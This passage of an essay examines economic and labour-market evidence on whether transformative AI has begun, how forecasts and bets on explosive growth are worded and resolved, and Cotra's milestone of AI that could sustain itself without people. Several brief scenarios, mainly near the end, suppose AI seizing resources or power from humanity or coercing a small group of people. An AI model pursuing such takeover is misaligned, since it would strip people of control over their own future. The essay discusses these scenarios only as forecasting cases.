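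In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. This is fast for a rich country, but quarterly growth varies widely. The chart accompanying *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% two quarters later. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026.

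The source of the growth matters as much as its speed. Brown attributes the latest upward revision partly to companies building data centers and buying software. This spending raises GDP at the time, even if the data centers and software are never put to good use. To transform the economy, AI would have to let people produce more with the same resources, which should show up in productivity.

American output per hour of work rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), although manufacturing managed only 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter, the increase was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s. Labor costs per unit of output fell in the quarter while prices rose, so workers'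 share of income probably fell a little. Nordhaus's test would require a fall in that share, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

The ratio between two growth rates can also mislead. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) reports that productivity growth in the European Union rose from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025. This is a sevenfold increase only because growth started so close to zero.

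The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Even with the higher figure added, world growth would be below 4%, far below the 20–30% in Cotra's definition. But 0.6 points is more than half of the rise in efficiency growth that Clark attributes to the industrial revolution in successful economies, so an early stage of a comparable transition could be this modest. If ordinary fluctuations are about 1.5 points a year, it would take 25 years of data to be reasonably sure that growth had risen by 0.6 points.

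Official forecasts are not strong evidence against a faster acceleration. The IMF assumes in its projections that the AI boom will moderate, which partly rules out such an acceleration from the start. Forecasters who expect next year to resemble this year are usually right, but they would miss the start of an acceleration.

### Jobs

Employment data can reveal changes in particular occupations long before economic growth changes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analyzed payroll records covering millions of American workers. In the August 2026 revision, with data through June, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Older workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they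 dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in work where AI does a task in place of a person, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do their work.

The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and accounted for exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, some of it began before generative AI, and the pattern was weaker in national surveys. They call the results descriptive, not causal, and found no sign of widespread job losses. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

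Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change this conclusion.

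Both studies can be right. A graduate who would once have become a programmer may take a job in an occupation less exposed to AI, which widens the gap in the payroll data without adding to unemployment. Together, the studies are fair evidence that AI has begun to change who gets hired for certain jobs. Earlier technologies did that too, including many far less important than the steam engine.

### Mathematics as an early case

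AI has also begun to produce original research in mathematics. Wiblin reported that by July 2026 AI models were making breakthroughs on famous problems, and that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of how points, lines and shapes can be arranged.

Original work of this kind is part of what Karnofsky's research description requires, but a few breakthroughs do not show how fast science as a whole is moving. Mathematics is unusually free of bottlenecks, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or factory, and a computer can often check it. The results are good evidence that AI can make discoveries where thinking is the main constraint, but much weaker evidence about medicine or energy, where progress also depends on physical work.

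### Whether the transition has begun

As of December 2026, AI has not yet caused a change comparable to the industrial revolution. World economic growth is ordinary, firms have hardly reorganized, and most people do the same kinds of work as before.

It is harder to say whether such a change is already assured. One test is to imagine that AI stopped improving today and people spent decades learning to use what exists. If the OECD's upper estimate of 0.6 points a year lasted a full century, people would be about 80% more productive than they would otherwise be. Even a doubling would be small beside the industrial revolution, which multiplied average income more than eightfold between 1800 and 2000, without De Long's adjustment for new goods. The estimate could be much too low, because it is based on current levels of adoption and may miss the value of faster science. But on the available evidence,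 today's models alone probably do not guarantee a transition of the required size.

The case for recognizing the transition now is much stronger if AI keeps improving. AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, and has begun to make discoveries in mathematics. Governments and companies could still stop or slow this, so by Muehlhauser's standard the impact is probably not locked in. Someone who thinks they won't could reasonably disagree.

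Whether the transition has begun depends on events that have not happened yet. Historians treat Watt's engine as part of the start of the industrial revolution because of the railways, factories and growth that followed. If engineers had only used it to pump water out of mines, historians would treat it as a minor development in mining. Similarly, the language models of the 2020s will count as the start of a transition only if a large enough one follows. Any claim today that the transition has or has not begun is therefore a forecast.

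## Whether a forecast of transformative AI can be resolved

If nobody can say for certain whether the transition has begun, it is unclear what a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 means. Forecasters usually check probabilities against outcomes. One standard method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036 and 0.81 if it has. Knowing which penalty applies requires a resolution criterion, which Karnofsky's definition does not include. Such a criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for what observation would settle the forecast and who decides.

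### The exchange of 2021

The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution raised this objection in a comment on Karnofsky's 2021 post about whether the world is trending toward transformative AI. In the post, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He described it only as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, "qualitatively different" future.

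The critic replied that this was far too vague for the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. Entrants have to know what they are predicting, and many things could count as a qualitatively different future. The comparison with the industrial revolution was a little more specific but still gave no way to measure an impact on the world's trajectory.

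Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague and that he could not simply ask superforecasters to forecast it. But he thought it described something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He expected most people to understand fairly well what he meant from Cotra's growth definition and his own description of PASTA.

The critic doubted this, since people could reasonably argue that existing software already qualified, and thought "transformative AI" was hardly clearer than "advanced AI". The critic also asked why, if the concept was unsuitable for forecasts that anyone could resolve, it was suitable for hundreds of pages of reports about the year it would arrive. In the critic's view, Karnofsky should at least state this limitation whenever he published a probability with a date.

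A forecast of transformative AI can be meaningful even though the term is vague. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will indisputably be transformative by 2036, a 75% chance that it clearly won't be, and a 15% chance of a borderline outcome. The forecaster's probability of transformative AI by 2036 is then between 10% and 25%, depending on how people classify borderline outcomes. This range is wider when borderline outcomes are more likely, which makes the forecast less precise.

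Karnofsky's 2016 forecast would also be easier to confirm than to refute. Affordable AI that could do most of the paid work of 2016 would confirm it at once. To declare it false, evaluators would also have to show that no technology that AI could have developed by 2036 will "ultimately" be credited with a transition.

### Threshold, cause and date

Karnofsky's wording leaves open how large the change must be, how much of it AI must cause, and which stage of the transition counts as its arrival.

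A forecaster can make the question precise by setting a numerical threshold, such as 30% annual economic growth. But the question is then about growth, and the forecaster still has to estimate how likely AI is to transform the world without growth that fast. Precision can also draw attention to the wrong details. If the milestone is AI that can replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, the date may depend on a few jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs have little to do with how soon safety research has to succeed.

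However a forecast is worded, no one can directly observe whether AI caused a transformation, because that depends on what would have happened without AI. The rule for resolving the forecast can omit AI altogether or leave the question of cause to a judge. A very high threshold also helps, since few other things could plausibly make the world economy grow by 30% in a year.

A rule can date transformative AI to the first year in which official figures pass the threshold. It cannot identify the moment when the impact became assured, which matters more to anyone hoping to influence it. Some forecasters leave such judgments to a panel. *Long list of AI questions*, for example, would use the best estimate of a "resolution council". The council would still need criteria for making that estimate.

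### Bets on economic growth

Several people have avoided the term "transformative AI" by betting on economic output. The economist Bryan Caplan has made two of these bets. His *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of a 2023 bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett and of a similar one between Barnett and Ted Sanders. His *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a later bet with Karnofsky, who wrote the 2016 definition. The largest stakes are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), an August agreement between two groups that include MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll.

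| Bet | The side expecting dramatic change wins if | Deadline | Its stake against its opponents' | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett v. Caplan | World output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak | January 1, 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% |
| Barnett v. Sanders | World output or energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak | January 1, 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20% |
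| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which the side expecting dramatic change would neither gain nor lose on average. It is only a rough guide to what the bettors believe, because money is worth less to people in a world that has suddenly become rich. Barnett and Caplan tied their stakes to the stock market for a similar reason, since $2,000 will be trivial by 2043 if Barnett is right.

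Caplan expects to win because of bottlenecks, especially political ones. He asks how output could grow so fast when it takes a decade to get building permits. But he could also win if he were wrong about AI. At 25% a year, the world economy would become 28 times as large in 15 years without meeting Barnett's condition. Barnett could also lose if AI took power from humanity and the human economy collapsed. The energy condition in his bet with Sanders helps with that case. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, from a group of forecasters, recommends a question about energy use because AI that seized the world's resources might cause GDP to collapse while using far more energy. But AI could take control long before energy use rose by 30% in a year.

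Even careful authors make wording mistakes. Barnett opened a market on his bet with Caplan on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Its title, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043*, matches the bet, but its rules require the growth to happen before 2040. If output jumped by 40% in 2041, Barnett would win the bet but the market would resolve as "no". Barnett also reserved the right to exclude data sources he considers unreliable.

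The 2026 bet has more thorough rules. The bettors chose one official data series and excluded rebounds from recessions by comparing each quarter with the highest one recorded at least a year earlier. If statisticians count AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. For results between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and a neutral arbiter will settle disputes.

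Yet the rules do not require AI to cause the growth. If a disaster killed 14% of Americans and left output unchanged, output per person would rise by 16% and MacAskill's side would win. His side would lose if AI instead raised growth to 14% a year for seven years, even though output per person would reach two and a half times its starting level.

Karnofsky's bet covers more of what he means by transformative AI, because he can win through either an economic boom or a catastrophe. Fourfold growth in 20 years means averaging only 7.2% a year, far below Cotra's threshold, but he believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period, including those in the computer age. Caplan has agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in outer space for their own purposes.

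This flexibility requires Karnofsky to trust his opponent, because Caplan decides whether output plausibly passed either limit. This bet, too, doesn't specify what must cause the change in output. Karnofsky could win if a nuclear war unrelated to AI halved world output, and he would lose if a permanent AI-run dictatorship had ordinary growth.

Markets that do mention the cause have other problems. Whoever resolves *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* is supposed to wait for a reasonable analysis of AI's role, perhaps from the OECD or the IMF. Even then, GDP can be misleading. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there. If AI companies did the same in another small country, its GDP could jump because of AI while people's lives there changed little.

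The prediction market *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double*, which covers 2025 to 2035, stood at 47% with only six traders. Nominal GDP includes inflation, so real growth of 2% a year and inflation of just over 5% would double it without AI contributing anything.

The writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet on whether the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as preferring indicators such as unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality to "fuzzy terms like AGI". These indicators are easier to measure, but an ordinary financial crisis could push several of them outside the normal range.

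### How forecasts change with the wording

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has several questions about explosive growth. One user, nostramus, based a question on Cotra's definition and quoted her explanation that she chose a tenfold acceleration because world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Cotra inferred that if people developed transformative AI in a given year, the world economy would more than double within four years. Growth of 20% a year would produce that doubling, but only if people started using the AI immediately.

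In July 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* expected world output to reach 25% above its previous peak about 3.4 years after AGI. Metaculus forecasters expected a much longer gap between transformative AI and 30% growth. In July 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037, compared with October 2050 for the first year in which output is more than 30% above its previous peak. By February 2026, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, the medians were May 2040 and October 2059. Forecasters therefore did not treat 30% growth as equivalent to transformative AI, and the gap they expected between the two had grown from 13 years to 19.

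Forecasts of the same growth threshold also contradict each other. The February figures imply a 25% chance that output exceeds 130% of its previous peak by August 2038. But in September 2025, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning, which leaves 15% for the same event by 2043. A question on the fastest growth in any year of this century, related to Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020), had a median of 11.2%. If that median is right, annual growth of 30% by 2059 is much less likely than not.

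A forecast of transformative AI with a clear resolution criterion can eventually be checked, but it may still be poor. These forecasts come from different groups at different times, and some of the groups have only a few dozen members. People also have little incentive to revise forecasts that nobody will score for decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute found inconsistent forecasts in a follow-up survey to a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The survey defined transformative AI as any case in which world output in a year exceeds 115% of its previous peak, with no mention of AI. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070, and the median expert gave it 16%. When the same survey asked about such growth by 2100 without calling it transformative AI, the medians were lower, at 3% and 10%, even though an event cannot be less likely to happen by 2100 than by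 2070. Some respondents were probably reacting to the words "transformative AI" as well as to the definition.

Forecasts were much higher under other definitions. When the institute defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation, the medians for 2070 were 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. In the tournament itself, superforecasters thought there was about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Relying on one philosopher's answer makes it clear how to resolve the question, but forecasters then have to predict his judgment as well as the progress of AI.

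### Whether a vague forecast can guide funding

A forecast can be useful to a funder even if the funder can never score its accuracy. Davidson explained in 2021 that Open Philanthropy wanted a working timeline for transformative AI, even though one was difficult to produce, to help it prioritize between causes. One could test this defense by asking which of Open Philanthropy's choices in 2016 would have changed if the definition had required a transition twice as large as the industrial revolution.

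Doubling the threshold would have lowered Karnofsky's 10% probability, but perhaps not by half. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the century's fastest annual growth would exceed 11.2% and a 25% chance that it would exceed 30.1%. If each doubling of the threshold cuts the probability by the same proportion, these forecasts imply a cut of about 40%, which would reduce his estimate to about 6%. This is only an illustration, since the forecasts are unreliable and cover only growth.

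Moving the threshold for transformative AI does not change the dangers, so a funder who adds up the expected harm from AI gets the same total wherever the threshold is set. Karnofsky thought AI would probably have been a focus area even without the forecast. Open Philanthropy's decision to concentrate on misuse and accidents would have made at least as much sense with a higher threshold. The decision most likely to change was giving AI more senior staff time than any other focus area, but a 6% chance of AI with twice the impact might have justified that too.

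A much lower threshold, such as the impact of electricity, would have mattered more because it would have made unemployment and inequality harder to treat as secondary concerns. Timing also matters, since Cotra would fund different work if transformative AI were near than if it were distant. Open Philanthropy could therefore tolerate a twofold uncertainty about the size of the transition more easily than a few decades' uncertainty about its date.

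The defense works less well for anyone outside the organization. Suppose that in 2036 AI does most research in mathematics and software, but the world economy grows by 5% a year. Karnofsky's supporters could say that transformative AI had arrived and his critics could deny it, so nobody could use the result to judge his forecasting. He can partly solve this problem by publishing more precise forecasts alongside the vague one, as he did in his bet with Caplan.

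### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) hoped that her milestone, AI that could outlive humanity, would be more concrete and less debatable than AGI. The milestone covers both the AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on.

To pass, the AI systems would have to repair their buildings and power supply, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new data centers. They would need to invent replacements as materials ran short, and they might have to protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks spelling out these consequences conveys an extreme ability better than phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people interpret in very different ways.

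The milestone avoids some of the problems with resolving forecasts of transformative AI. Its threshold is clear because the AI must need no people at all, and nobody has to work out how much of an economic boom AI caused. But it depends on deployment. AI that could run power plants would not qualify if people still ran them and the AI could not take over in time. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of having the necessary technology, and thinks anyone who doubts this has an important disagreement with her about the future.

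Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and was more likely than not to exist by early 2036. In their debate in Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was 50 years. He doubts that companies can soon make robots with hands as good as a person's that are also cheap and easy to repair. He also thinks that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those tasks, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. Observers can follow this dispute by checking how many humanoid robots companies make, how long they last and how well their hands work.

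Nobody can run the test, so an evaluator would have to judge what would happen without people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and it is unclear whether the few remaining humans are replaceable. In Asterisk, she suggested mapping the whole supply chain and tracking how many people the current AI population needs. She guessed the number was tens of millions. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

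Cotra's self-sufficiency test also leaves out much of what Karnofsky wanted to include. AI could cure most diseases, enable a dictatorship or help start a nuclear war while it still depended on people, and Cotra accepts that it might take over the world before it became self-sufficient. An economy growing by 30% a year would fail the test if it still needed a few thousand technicians to repair the robots. The test also doesn't require any effect on people's lives, so a small, isolated colony of machines could meet it.
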